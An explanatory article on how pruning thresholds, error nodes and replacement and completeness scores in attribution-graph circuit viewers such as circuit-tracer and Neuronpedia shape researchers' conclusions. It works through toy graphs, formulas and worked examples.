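# How pruning thresholds and hidden error terms in circuit viewers shape researchers' conclusions

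## What a circuit viewer shows and what is removed before it opens

A circuit viewer is an interactive program for inspecting how a language model arrived at one output. It draws the computation as a graph, with the words of the prompt along the bottom, the predicted next word at the top, and nodes for the intermediate steps in between. An arrow joins two nodes where one feeds directly into the other. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks in terms people can follow, use these graphs to form hypotheses about how a model does something, then publish simplified drawings of the graphs.

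A circuit viewer shows only a small part of the graph the software computed. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind today's viewers and reported that even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, the arrows between nodes. The graph a researcher opens often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A published figure is smaller still and may have a dozen boxes.

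### One completion as a graph

The running example in *Circuit Tracing* is a made-up acronym. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, gave a small 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model continued with "DAG)". Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. DAG is a single token for this model, so one graph can cover the whole answer.

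The model is a transformer, a stack of layers through which each token's representation passes. In most layers, attention moves information between token positions, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms what has collected at each position. Individual MLP neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to many unrelated concepts, so researchers train an auxiliary network, a transcoder, to imitate the MLP using features. Features are learned units that are active on few inputs and often correspond to a concept a person can name. A per-layer transcoder writes to one layer, while a cross-layer transcoder reads at one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and all later ones. The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for this model had 10 million features, of which 88 on average were active at a given token.

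Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives the replacement model, a rough copy of the original. On test prompts where the original model predicted correctly but without high confidence, the two models' top predictions matched about half the time.

A replacement model that often gives a different answer from the original would be of limited use in explaining it, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. They freeze the attention patterns at their values from the original run, so the resulting graph cannot show why the model attended where it did. They also add back the transcoder's error at each layer and position. These changes make the outputs match the original exactly, but as Ameisen and colleagues point out, this does not guarantee that the two models reach the answer by the same mechanism.

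The attribution graph maps the direct effects inside this local replacement model. It has four types of node. Token nodes stand for the words of the prompt, such as "Digital". Feature nodes stand for active features at particular positions. For example, one feature might respond to the word "digital", and another, which researchers label "say DAG", might promote "DAG" as the next token. Output nodes stand for the candidate next tokens. Error nodes stand for the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reconstruct. They have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, and researchers cannot interpret them.

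An arrow's weight is the amount its source adds to or subtracts from its target. Because the method freezes or bypasses the model's nonlinear parts, the weights of the arrows into a feature add up exactly to that feature's input, but only when the arrows from error nodes are included.

For DAG, the simplified diagram has three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word promote features for saying its first letter in the right place, and these lead to "say DAG" and to the output. Other features represent that the text is in the middle of an acronym. The word "National" contributes almost nothing.

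To reduce millions of edges to a graph like this, the software first scores every node for its influence on the output. It ignores the signs of the arrows, so suppressing counts as much as promoting, and rescales the arrows into each node to add up to one, so that each arrow represents a share of the node's input. If a "say DAG" feature supplies half of what reaches the output, and a "Digital" feature supplies a fifth of what reaches "say DAG", the path through both carries a tenth of what reaches the output. A node's influence is the total over all its paths to the output. The software keeps the most influential nodes until together they account for a set share of the total, called the node threshold (roughly 80 per cent by default), and then applies an edge threshold to the arrows among the remaining nodes.

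Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. A pruned graph with 20,000 edges would have started with about ten million. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds "arbitrary". They set them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough for people to read.

Pruned influence is the influence carried by the nodes and edges that the thresholds removed. The unexplained residual is the influence that enters the graph through error nodes. Loosening the threshold restores pruned features, but only a better transcoder can turn the contents of an error node into features.

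### From the model to a sentence in a paper

Pruning is one reduction among several. Between the running model and a published claim about it, the same computation goes through seven versions.

| Version | Where the choice lies | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Original model on one prompt | Researcher, who picks the prompt and the output to explain | Behaviour on all other prompts |
| Local replacement model | Whoever trained the transcoder; software does the rest | Any reading of what the transcoder missed; the reasons for the attention patterns |
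| Full attribution graph | Software, within limits that the user can change | Inactive features, unlikely outputs, features beyond the size limit |
| Pruned graph | Software, at thresholds from the user or the defaults | Nodes and edges with little influence |
| Pinned subgraph | Researcher | Nodes that seem dull, redundant or unreadable |
| Supernode diagram | Researcher | Differences among the merged features |
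| Sentence in a paper | Researcher | Weights, side paths, exceptions |

Building a graph from a single prompt already limits what researchers can conclude from it. In a joint 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode describe attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computed 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

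Even the "full" graph has built-in limits. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those make up 95 per cent of the probability. Users can also cap the number of nodes, because longer prompts activate more features. The default cap is 7,500 feature nodes in version 0.5.0 on PyPI, the public index of Python software, which a developer uploaded from a fork of the original code. On a long prompt, some active features may therefore be missing before pruning begins.

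The procedure is mechanical up to the pruned graph, so anyone with the same model, transcoder, prompt and settings should get much the same result. After that, it depends on the researcher's judgement. The researcher clicks on nodes to pin them, and the paper presents the subgraph of pinned nodes as the circuit. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not measure how much of the model's behaviour their hand-picked subgraphs account for, since these often leave out "boring" but necessary parts, such as features that register that the prompt is a maths problem. That is a fair reason, because a figure with every necessary feature in it would be unreadable, but someone who has only the figure cannot tell whether anything important was left out.

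Next the researcher merges pinned features into supernodes. In the DAG graph, three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's initial D matters for this prompt, so one box reasonably holds all three. The boxes hide how many features they contain. The "say D_" box contains six and the "say _A" box contains one, but they look equivalent in a schematic. Some groupings are looser. In a graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan, the researchers put a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the basketball player in the "Michael Jordan" box, because its role on that prompt fitted. They tried to automate the grouping by clustering, but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed.

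Labelling features also involves choices. Neuronpedia, an open-source website where anyone can browse features and graphs, hosts a graph from the library's developers for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The web address Hanna and colleagues link to lists 26 pinned nodes and groups 19 of them into five supernodes. One of the 19, a feature in layer 21, has had at least three descriptions. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) reports that Neuronpedia's older automatic labelling method described it as a mix of locations, political words and code, while the newer method labelled it "cities". The annotated graph puts it in a box called "capital cities / say a capital city". These descriptions don't quite conflict, but a reader would explain the graph differently with each. Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable than automatic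 ones, but they made many labelling mistakes of their own on addition, where a feature can be checked against every two-digit problem. For example, they mistook a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 for one that represents any sum ending in 5.

The last step is to summarize the diagram in a sentence. "The model assembles the acronym from the first letters of three words" is a reasonable summary of the DAG diagram, but it omits the features that detect an acronym and the arrows that run directly from each group of features to the output. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this simplification, calling their case studies "necessarily simplified stories" of an already limited understanding.

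### The viewers in use

Anthropic released its own interface with *Circuit Tracing* in March 2025. The public version is simpler than the one the company uses internally and lacks several of its analysis tools. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the circuit-tracer library, which Hanna and Piotrowski wrote as Anthropic fellows, and a hosted version on Neuronpedia. Lin reported that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs on the site by mid-June. The joint review later that year put the figure at more than 7,000.

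The library opens its graphs in a browser window with four panes. The first shows the whole pruned graph, the second the selected node's strongest connections, the third the texts that most activate the selected feature, and the fourth the pinned subgraph. A control in the first pane adjusts the level of filtering, but it can only remove more of the graph, because the library prunes the graph before writing the files for the browser. To restore a node that the original thresholds removed, someone has to regenerate the files.

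On Neuronpedia, users can change the pruning settings when they generate a graph. The page's URL stores the pinned nodes, the supernodes and their labels, and can also store a threshold. The URL of the Dallas graph contains a pruning threshold of 0.6, which is tighter than the library's usual setting, and a visitor who follows the link has no particular reason to notice. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* also has menus for the model, the set of transcoders and the graph. The transcoder menu is easy to overlook, but it determines which features can appear.

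In June 2025 Neuronpedia could generate graphs on demand only for Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. It added Alibaba's Qwen3 4B that August (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*) and announced graphs for Gemma 3 in January 2026. The library's PyPI package lists transcoders for Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2 1B, five Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, and Gemma-3 models of up to 27 billion. Since the January release, users can also adapt the library to other open models, but this requires transcoders for those models, which are expensive to train. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, Neuronpedia displays the graphs from Anthropic's paper. Researchers can also upload graphs made by other means.

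The standard graph still has the four node types of the DAG example. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) introduced a different kind of graph in April 2026 for one model, Qwen3-1.7B. It uses interpretable units that the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University trained for attention as well as for the MLPs. Neuronpedia draws the attention units as triangles and lists the features that made each one attend from one position to another. Readers of any other graph should assume that its attention patterns are frozen and unexplained.

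### When a mechanism is missing from the screen

The DAG diagram has no strong path from "National", and this absence has several possible explanations. The model may hardly use the word, since the prompt already contains the N. Ameisen and colleagues suspect instead that "National" matters mainly through the attention patterns, which their method does not explain. From the diagram alone, one also cannot rule out that the word acts through scattered weak features that fell below the threshold, or that its contribution went into the error nodes.

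Error nodes are also a common problem. Hanna and colleagues warn that graphs may fail to capture important mechanisms when much of the flow starts from error nodes, and Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases these nodes are too prevalent to trace the important circuit. On the screen, these absences can all look the same, as a place where no feature appears. When an expected mechanism is missing from the graph, how can a researcher tell whether the model lacks it, the threshold removed it, or the transcoder missed it?

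## How node and edge thresholds select what stays in the graph

The threshold is the easiest of the three explanations to check because pruning follows a fixed rule. Anyone with the unpruned graph can work out why a particular node disappeared. Ameisen and colleagues published the rule as pseudocode, a program outline meant for people to read.

### How the software scores a node

The software starts from a square table, A, with one row and one column for each node. The entry in row j and column i is the weight of the edge from node i to node j, so each row lists everything that feeds into one node. The software drops the signs of the weights and rescales each row to add up to 1. The rows for prompt tokens and error nodes stay at zero because those nodes have no inputs.

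Each entry in A gives the strength of a single arrow from one node to another. Multiplying A by itself gives the combined strength of all two-arrow routes between each pair of nodes, multiplying by A again gives that of all three-arrow routes, and so on. Adding these tables gives B = A + A² + A³ + …, the total strength of all routes from each node to every other. The series ends after a finite number of terms because arrows only run forwards through the model, so no route can loop back on itself. The pseudocode computes B with the equivalent formula B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

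If the graph has one output, that output's row in B lists every node's influence on it. If the graph has several, the software multiplies each output's row by the probability the model gave that output and adds the results.

The printed pseudocode appears to have a slip here. It multiplies B by the output weights as a column on the right, which selects B's columns for the outputs instead of its rows. Those columns hold the routes that start at an output, and no arrows leave an output, so every node would score zero. A reimplementation should put the weights on the left of B, as a row.

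In an example graph with eight nodes, the output, L, gets 0.50 of its input from feature F1, 0.25 from F2, 0.10 from F3 and 0.15 from R2, an error node in a late layer. F1 gets 0.76 of its input from token T1 and 0.24 from R1, an error node in an early layer. F2 and F3 get all of their input from token T2.

The four nodes that feed L directly have no other route to it, so each one's influence equals its share of L's input. T1 reaches L only through F1, so its influence is 0.76 × 0.50 = 0.38. R1 takes the same route, and its influence is 0.24 × 0.50 = 0.12. T2 reaches L through both F2 and F3, so its influence is 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35. The seven influences add up to 1.85.

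### The cut on nodes

At a node threshold of 0.8, the software keeps four of these seven nodes:

| Node | Influence on L | Running total | Share of 1.85 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, feature | 0.50 | 0.50 | 27% | Stays |
| T1, token | 0.38 | 0.88 | 48% | Stays |
| T2, token | 0.35 | 1.23 | 66% | Stays |
| F2, feature | 0.25 | 1.48 | 80% | Stays |
| R2, late error | 0.15 | 1.63 | 88% | Goes |
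| R1, early error | 0.12 | 1.75 | 95% | Goes |
| F3, feature | 0.10 | 1.85 | 100% | Goes |

Two chains remain, one from T1 through F1 to L and one from T2 through F2 to L. Every node in them is either a word of the prompt or a feature that a person could label. The graph looks fully explained, although 27 per cent of the influence reaching L began in an error node.

F3 is a simple case of pruned influence, while the two error nodes are both pruned and unexplained.

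The pruning rule is ambiguous about whether to keep the node that crosses the threshold, though this doesn't show in the example because the surviving nodes account for exactly 80 per cent. The pseudocode keeps nodes while the running share is at or below the threshold, so it drops the node that crosses it. Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators*, which sets out the site's format for graph files, describes the setting as keeping the minimum number of nodes that reach the threshold, which would include that node. With a threshold of 0.79, the pseudocode would drop F2, while Neuronpedia's version would keep it. One node rarely matters in a graph of hundreds, but here F2 is the only remaining link between T2 and the output.

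### Whether error nodes compete with features

The toy result depends on ranking error nodes alongside features and tokens. The pseudocode ranks every type of node together. Hanna and colleagues write that circuit-tracer prunes with the same algorithm, so it probably ranks error nodes this way too.

That description doesn't fully settle how error nodes are treated, because nobody can run the pseudocode exactly as printed. An output has no outgoing arrows, so its influence is zero and the node cut would remove it. A working program has to make an exception for outputs, and its developers may have made other exceptions too. According to the Hanna and colleagues package page, the library's pruning code is in graph.py. Finding out how error nodes were treated in a particular graph requires reading that file in the version of the library that produced the graph.

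Other tools prune differently. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) prunes graphs of an image generator with thresholds of 0.8 and 0.98 but keeps every error node.

Even where error nodes are ranked against features, they aren't always pruned. Each one holds everything the transcoder missed at one layer and one position, whereas the readable part of the computation is spread over many features. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model covers 17 layers, so each token has at most 17 error nodes, compared with an average of 88 active features. If the transcoder reconstructs a layer badly, the error node there will be large and will probably stay in the graph. The greater risk is that several medium-sized error nodes each fall below the threshold. In the toy graph, R1 and R2 rank fifth and sixth, but together they account for 0.27 of what reaches L, slightly more than F2 does.

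### The cut on edges

The second step scores each remaining arrow by multiplying its share of its target's input by the target's influence. An arrow therefore scores high only if it supplies much of the input to an influential target. For arrows into an output, the software uses the output's probability instead of its influence. It then keeps the highest-scoring arrows until their combined share of the total score reaches the edge threshold.

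Before pruning edges, the algorithm recalculates all the shares using only the nodes that survived. In the toy graph, L now gets 0.67 of its input from F1 and 0.33 from F2. T1 used to supply 76 per cent of F1's input, but now supplies all of it because R1 has been removed. The four arrows score 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.33. The first three account for 83 per cent of the total, so an edge threshold of 0.98 keeps all four.

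The 98 per cent is therefore a share of what remained after the node cut, and the software leaves the removed error nodes out of the total. This need not change the weights that a reader sees. The example arrow in Neuronpedia's file format has a weight of about 13, which can't be a share. But even if the viewer shows the original weight of the arrow from T1 to F1, the reader can't tell what else fed into F1.

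An edge threshold of 0.98 can remove most of the arrows it is applied to, even though it discards a much smaller share of influence than a node threshold of 0.8. If arrows were spread evenly among the nodes, the tenfold cut in nodes would cut the arrows by a factor of about 100. Ameisen and colleagues report a 500-fold reduction, so the edge threshold would have to cut the arrows by another factor of five, removing roughly four in five of the remaining arrows but only 2 per cent of the remaining influence. Real graphs are not that even, so this is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that many very weak arrows disappear at this stage.

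### Defaults and earlier caps

Two limits apply before either threshold. The defaults on the Hanna and colleagues package page for version 0.5.0 are:

| Setting | Default | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The 10 most likely, or fewer if they reach 0.95 of the probability | Every less likely next token |
| Feature nodes | 7,500 | Active features beyond the cap |
| Node threshold | 0.8 | Nodes at the bottom of the ranking |
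| Edge threshold | 0.98 | Arrows at the bottom of the ranking |

With 88 active features per token, as in the 18-layer model, a prompt would reach the feature cap after about 85 tokens. This length may differ for other transcoders.

Ameisen and colleagues describe one way of building a graph under such a cap. The software starts at the outputs and traces back from the nodes that seem most influential so far, updating its estimates of influence as it goes, until it has explored a set number of nodes. During this process, it treats unexplored nodes as errors. The estimates can only include routes through explored nodes, so a feature that acts through unexplored ones will look weaker than it is and may never be explored itself. A reader who raises the node threshold on the finished graph can't recover anything that the software left out at this stage.

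Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds "arbitrary". Such thresholds are reasonable in a tool for exploring, but falling just below one is no reason to treat a node as unimportant.

Even the library's developers don't always use the defaults. The Dallas graph uses a pruning threshold of 0.6, and the paper by Hanna and colleagues links to a second case study that uses 0.7. Its sample code uses an edge threshold of 0.95. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) treats the choice of thresholds as a source of uncertainty and compares graphs at several settings.

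A graph file need not record the settings that produced it. Neuronpedia's format has optional fields for the node and edge thresholds and for the earlier caps, but the only required metadata are the graph's short name, the model, the prompt and its tokens. If someone uploads a graph without the pruning settings, the next person to open it may be unable to tell whether the creator pruned it at 0.6 or 0.9.

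### Why 80 per cent of influence is not 80 per cent of the behaviour

Ameisen and colleagues say in their main text that the default settings reduce the "behavior explained" by only 20 per cent. In their appendix, they say more cautiously that the thresholds correspond "very roughly speaking" to the share of total influence lost. The appendix's wording is better because total influence counts the same contribution more than once.

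All influence on L in the toy graph starts at a token or an error node, and the influences of those four nodes (0.38, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.12) add up to 1. The total for all nodes is 1.85 because it also includes the features that pass this influence along. The route from T1 through F1 has a strength of 0.38, which counts toward both T1's score and F1's. The route from R2 goes straight to L, so it counts only once.

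The total is the average number of nodes on a route, weighted by the route's strength. In the toy graph, routes with two nodes before the output carry 0.85 of what reaches L, and the route with one node carries 0.15, so the total is 1.85. The node threshold keeps 80 per cent of that total.

The share of influence carried by routes that survive from end to end is a better guide to what the pruned graph explains. Two such routes remain, with strengths of 0.38 and 0.25, so the pruned graph traces 63 per cent of the influence on L from the prompt to the output. Of the other 37 per cent, 27 percentage points come from the error nodes and 10 from the route through F3. The node cut counts all of T2's 0.35 influence as kept, even though 0.10 of it passed through F3 and no longer has a route to the output.

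Long chains widen the gap. Suppose 85 per cent of an output's input came through a single chain of ten nodes and the other 15 per cent came from one late error node. The chain would add 8.5 to the summed influence and the error node would add 0.15. The error node would then rank last, with less than 2 per cent of the total, although it supplied 15 per cent of the output's input. Many of the mechanisms that researchers find most interesting take several steps. In the DAG graph, a route through an "Analytics" feature, a "say DA_" feature and a "say DAG" feature counts four times, once for each feature and once for the token where it starts.

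### What tends to rank low

Some evidence supports the ranking. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence predicted this change better than the weight of its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than how active the feature was. Influence is therefore a sensible way to decide which individual features to look at first, but the experiment didn't measure the combined effect of a group of weak features.

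The rule ranks each node individually. If one feature supplies half of a node's input and fifty others supply the other half at 1 per cent each, only the first is likely to survive pruning.

How a transcoder divides a concept into features can therefore change what appears on the screen. Suppose a different transcoder splits F2 into five features, each supplying 0.05 of L's input and each fed by T2. The model and the total influence of 1.85 stay the same, but the five new features rank below R2, R1 and F3. At a threshold of 0.8, the pseudocode now keeps F1, T1, T2 and R2, an error node that was not in the graph before. It removes all five new features, so T2 stays in the graph with no path to the output.

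A single concept is often split across several similar features, and researchers merge these into supernodes only after the software has pruned the graph. By then, a group that would have ranked high as a single unit may have lost most of its members.

Related methods have the same weakness. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* examines attribution patching, a fast way of estimating how much each connection in a model matters. It uses a well-studied task in which the model has to work out who receives something, as in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The known mechanism includes attention heads, called S-inhibition heads, that steer the model away from the repeated name, but attribution patching prunes them when it keeps only a small circuit. The paper describes these heads as cooperative components and recovers them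 by using attribution patching only for a first selection, then a slower and more faithful method for the final circuit. Attribution patching scores connections differently from the influence rule, so this result is a reason for caution about rankings of individual parts, but it doesn't measure how often circuit viewers make the same mistake.

The ranking also ignores the direction of an effect. This keeps strongly suppressing features from falling to the bottom of the list, but it means the score counts opposing effects in full even when they cancel. For example, a feature with inputs of +10, −9 and +1 has a net input of 2. Removing the +1 input would halve that to 1, yet the rule gives it only 5 per cent of the influence, while the two inputs that almost cancel get 50 and 45 per cent.

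The remaining arrows can also misrepresent the balance between positive and negative inputs. For example, a feature might receive +6 from one source and −0.5 from each of ten others, for a net input of +1. By absolute value, the positive source has 55 per cent of the influence and each negative source has less than 5 per cent. If pruning removes the negative sources, the reader sees one strong positive arrow into a feature whose net input was only +1.

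The software also weights each output by its probability, which reduces the influence of features that support or suppress a rival answer. In the Dallas case study from Hanna and colleagues, Gemma-2 2B gave "Austin" a probability of 44 per cent and "Texas" 4 per cent. A feature that supplied half of the input to "Texas" would get an influence of about 0.02 from it, slightly less than a feature would get from supplying a twentieth of the input to "Austin". If the model gives its top token a probability of 95 per cent or more, circuit-tracer traces back from that token alone, and the graph contains no rival answers.

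Pruning makes successful suppression particularly hard to see. In the Michael Jordan graph, basketball features have negative arrows to the output "football". The more these features lower the probability of "football", the less those arrows count towards the features' influence. These features stay in the graph because they also promote "basketball", but a feature that only suppressed "football" could easily fall below the cut. A researcher might then conclude that "football" was never a candidate output.

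Tracing back from the difference between two outputs partly avoids this problem. Circuit-tracer lets users choose "Austin" minus "Texas" as the target. A feature that raises both equally then has no direct effect on the target, and one that only suppresses "Texas" counts in full. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses this approach to study failures on realistic benchmarks. The nodes in its graphs are the model's internal states at each layer and token. It keeps the sign on every arrow and discards any node with no remaining path to the target, which would also remove the stranded T2 from the toy graph. The researcher still has to choose the rival output in advance, and a different rival can give a different graph.

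## What the replacement and completeness scores measure

Two pruned graphs can look equally tidy even if error nodes contributed much more to one computation than to the other. To tell such graphs apart, Ameisen and colleagues calculate a replacement score and a completeness score, which both measure how much influence comes from error nodes. The scores range from 0 to 1, where 1 means that error nodes contribute nothing to the graph.

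The local replacement model's output doesn't show how much of the original model's computation the features capture. If a transcoder had no active features, the error nodes would hold the MLPs' entire output, and the local replacement model's output would still match the original exactly.

### The two formulas

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at prompt tokens:

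replacement = token influence ÷ (token influence + error influence)

Features don't appear in this formula because they only pass on influence that started elsewhere. In the toy graph from the previous section, the tokens T1 and T2 have influences of 0.38 and 0.35, and the error nodes R1 and R2 have 0.12 and 0.15. The replacement score is therefore 0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.27) = 0.73.

The completeness score is an average over all the nodes that have inputs. For each of these nodes, the software works out what share of the input comes from features and tokens, then weights that share by the node's influence:

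completeness = Σ(weight × explained share) ÷ Σ(weight)

An output node's weight is the probability the model gave it, which is 1 in the toy graph for simplicity. The calculation has four rows:

| Node | Weight | Share of input not from error nodes | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, output | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| F1, feature | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| F2, feature | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| F3, feature | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
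| Total | 1.85 | | 1.58 |

Completeness is 1.58 ÷ 1.85 = 0.85.

### Why completeness is higher

Ameisen and colleagues write that completeness gives more "partial credit", while the replacement score rewards complete explanations. For example, suppose a chain of features leads from a token to an output in ten steps, and at each step 90 per cent of the input comes from the previous node and 10 per cent from an error node. Completeness is 0.90, because every node is 90 per cent explained. The replacement score is 0.35, because only 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, of the influence on the output started at the token.

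A single error node can reduce the replacement score to zero even when most nodes are fully explained. Suppose an output depends entirely on one feature, that feature entirely on a second, and the second entirely on an error node. Two of the three nodes are fully explained, so completeness is 0.67, but replacement is zero. The graph correctly shows the last two steps of the computation but not how the prompt led to them.

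The two scores are closely related, because the same error influence lowers both. The replacement score divides this influence by the total strength of all routes to the output. The completeness score divides it by the total weight of the nodes with inputs, which counts each route once for every arrow in it. It follows that:

1 − completeness = (1 − replacement) ÷ average number of arrows per route

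The average number of arrows per route includes routes that start at error nodes and weights each route by its strength. For the toy graph, this average is 1.85. Dividing 0.27 by 1.85 gives 0.15, which is the shortfall in the graph's completeness score.

A completeness score of 0.90 therefore corresponds to a replacement score of 0.80 if routes have two arrows on average, but only 0.50 if they have five. The replacement score is the right one to report for a claim that a graph traces an answer back to the prompt. Completeness is more useful for a claim about one step, such as which features activated "say DAG", though the explained share of that node's input would be better still.

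### The toy graph after pruning

At a node threshold of 0.8, pruning removes F3, R1 and R2. The new scores depend on how the software treats the influence these nodes supplied.

Ameisen and colleagues count pruned nodes as error when they use the scores to decide how far to prune. Under this convention, L still gets 0.50 of its input from F1 and 0.25 from F2, and the remaining 0.25 is unexplained. The surviving routes carry 63 per cent of the influence from the tokens to L, so the replacement score falls to 0.63. For completeness, L contributes 1.00 × 0.75, F1 contributes 0.50 × 0.76 and F2 contributes 0.25 × 1.00. These add up to 1.38 out of a total weight of 1.75, so the completeness score is 0.79.

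Alternatively, the software might ignore the removed nodes and rescale the remaining inputs, as the pruning algorithm does before it cuts edges. No error nodes are left, so both scores are 1.00. The transcoder is no better than before, but pruning has removed the nodes that represented its errors.

A tool that always keeps error nodes gives a third result. If it drops only F3 and then rescales, the token routes carry 0.63 out of the remaining 0.90, so the replacement score is 0.70.

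| Toy graph | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Pruned, with removed nodes counted as error | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Pruned, with error nodes kept and F3 ignored | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Pruned, with all removed nodes ignored | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All four rows describe the same model, prompt and transcoder. To interpret a score, the reader needs to know which graph it describes and what the software did with the pruned part.

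Ameisen and colleagues use completeness, the more lenient score, to measure the 20 per cent loss from pruning. In the toy graph, pruning lowers completeness by about 8 per cent of its value and replacement by about 14 per cent, so a reader shouldn't assume that a pruned graph keeps 80 per cent of its replacement score.

### Cancelling effects

The rule that removed nodes count as error can still be applied in ways that give different results. Lindsey and colleagues describe their procedure in an appendix. When pruning removes a feature, they add its output to the error node at the same layer and position, and only then take absolute values and rescale.

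Adding hidden effects before dropping their signs allows them to cancel. Suppose a feature receives +6 from visible features, +3 from a removed feature and −2 from the error node at the removed feature's layer and position. If the software drops the signs first, the hidden sources supply 5 of 11 units, or 45 per cent. If it adds +3 and −2 first, they supply 1 of 7 units, or 14 per cent. The lower figure is a fair measure of the net hidden effect, but it doesn't show how large the individual effects are. A reader who restored the removed feature would find an input half as strong as all the visible ones combined.

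Cancelling can also make a graph look worse than it is. Suppose two error nodes contribute +5 and −5 to a feature that gets +2 from other features. The errors cancel out, but the score uses absolute values, so they make up 10 of the 12 units of input and the feature counts as only 17 per cent explained.

Ameisen and colleagues also mention setting negative weights to zero instead of dropping their signs. A feature that receives +6 from other features and −4 from an error node is 60 per cent explained if the software uses absolute values, but fully explained if it sets the negative weight to zero. Anyone comparing scores from two programs should check that both treat negative weights the same way.

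### What circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia do

Circuit-tracer scores the graph before pruning it. Hanna and colleagues describe the replacement score as a way to analyse the full table of direct effects, and the library prunes the graph only when it prepares the files for the viewer. The score therefore applies to the unpruned graph, apart from any features that the earlier cap excluded. For the toy graph, a researcher would get a replacement score of 0.73 and then open a pruned graph in which only 63 per cent of the influence on L can be traced back to the prompt.

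Neuronpedia also reports both scores, but its description of the file format doesn't specify whether they change with the threshold slider. The format stores an influence value for each node, which the viewer uses to filter nodes by the threshold, but has no field for either score. If someone prunes a graph before uploading it, the file lacks the removed nodes, so the site can't include them in a score unless their influence was first added to the error nodes.

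A user can check how the slider affects the score by noting the score and then tightening the threshold. If the score stays the same, it applies to the graph as it was first loaded. If it falls, the program is probably counting the hidden features against it. If it rises towards 1 as error nodes disappear, the program is probably rescaling the score to the nodes that remain, and the score shouldn't be reported in a paper.

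Researchers can also calculate replacement and completeness for nodes they pinned by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), which tests a way of grouping features automatically, describes this version of Neuronpedia's scores. Replacement is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that flows through grouped features, and completeness is the weighted share of incoming edges that start from them. Features outside the groups don't count toward either score, even if they are perfectly readable.

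If a researcher pinned only T1, F1 and L in the toy graph and the software counted everything else as error, replacement would be 0.38 and completeness 0.59. These low scores would result from both the researcher's choice of nodes and the transcoder's errors. Giving only the unpruned score of 0.73 next to a figure with those three nodes would greatly overstate what the figure explains.

Programs can also differ in how they treat nodes without inputs. Completeness averages the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, but tokens and error nodes have no input. A program that calculates "one minus the error share" for every node gives each of these nodes a 1. In the toy graph, this adds 1.00 to both totals, so completeness becomes 2.58 ÷ 2.85 = 0.91 instead of 0.85. This also counts R1 and R2 as fully explained, although they are the two nodes nobody can interpret.

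The quickest way to find out which version a program uses is to score the toy graph with it and see whether the result is 0.85 or 0.91. For circuit-tracer, the package by Hanna and colleagues, the graph.py file should also show which version it uses. The replacement score is the same in both versions.

### Values for real transcoders

The best-known reference values come from Ameisen and colleagues, for dictionaries of 10 million features trained on their 18-layer model:

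| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These values most likely come from a single prompt and are not averages. Each row links to a graph of the same prompt, named "uspto-telephone", and Ameisen and colleagues present the table as a set of representative graphs for the reader to explore. They plot average scores for unpruned graphs in a separate chart. The linked graphs open with the default pruning, but the table doesn't show whether the scores were calculated before or after it. Citing 0.61 as the typical score of a cross-layer transcoder, or using it as a pass mark, would be a mistake.

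Route length can explain why the two transcoders have almost the same completeness but very different replacement scores. If both columns follow the formulas above, the cross-layer graph has about 0.39 ÷ 0.20 = 1.95 arrows per route, and the per-layer graph has about 0.63 ÷ 0.22 = 2.9. The nodes in the two graphs are about equally well explained, but routes back to the prompt are longer in the per-layer graph, and each step loses some influence to error nodes.

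Ameisen and colleagues measured path length directly on another prompt and found a similar difference. Paths from tokens to the output averaged 2.3 arrows with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer one. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaces the whole path with features in layer 1. If the transcoder misses one feature in a long path like this, researchers can't trace the path back past that point.

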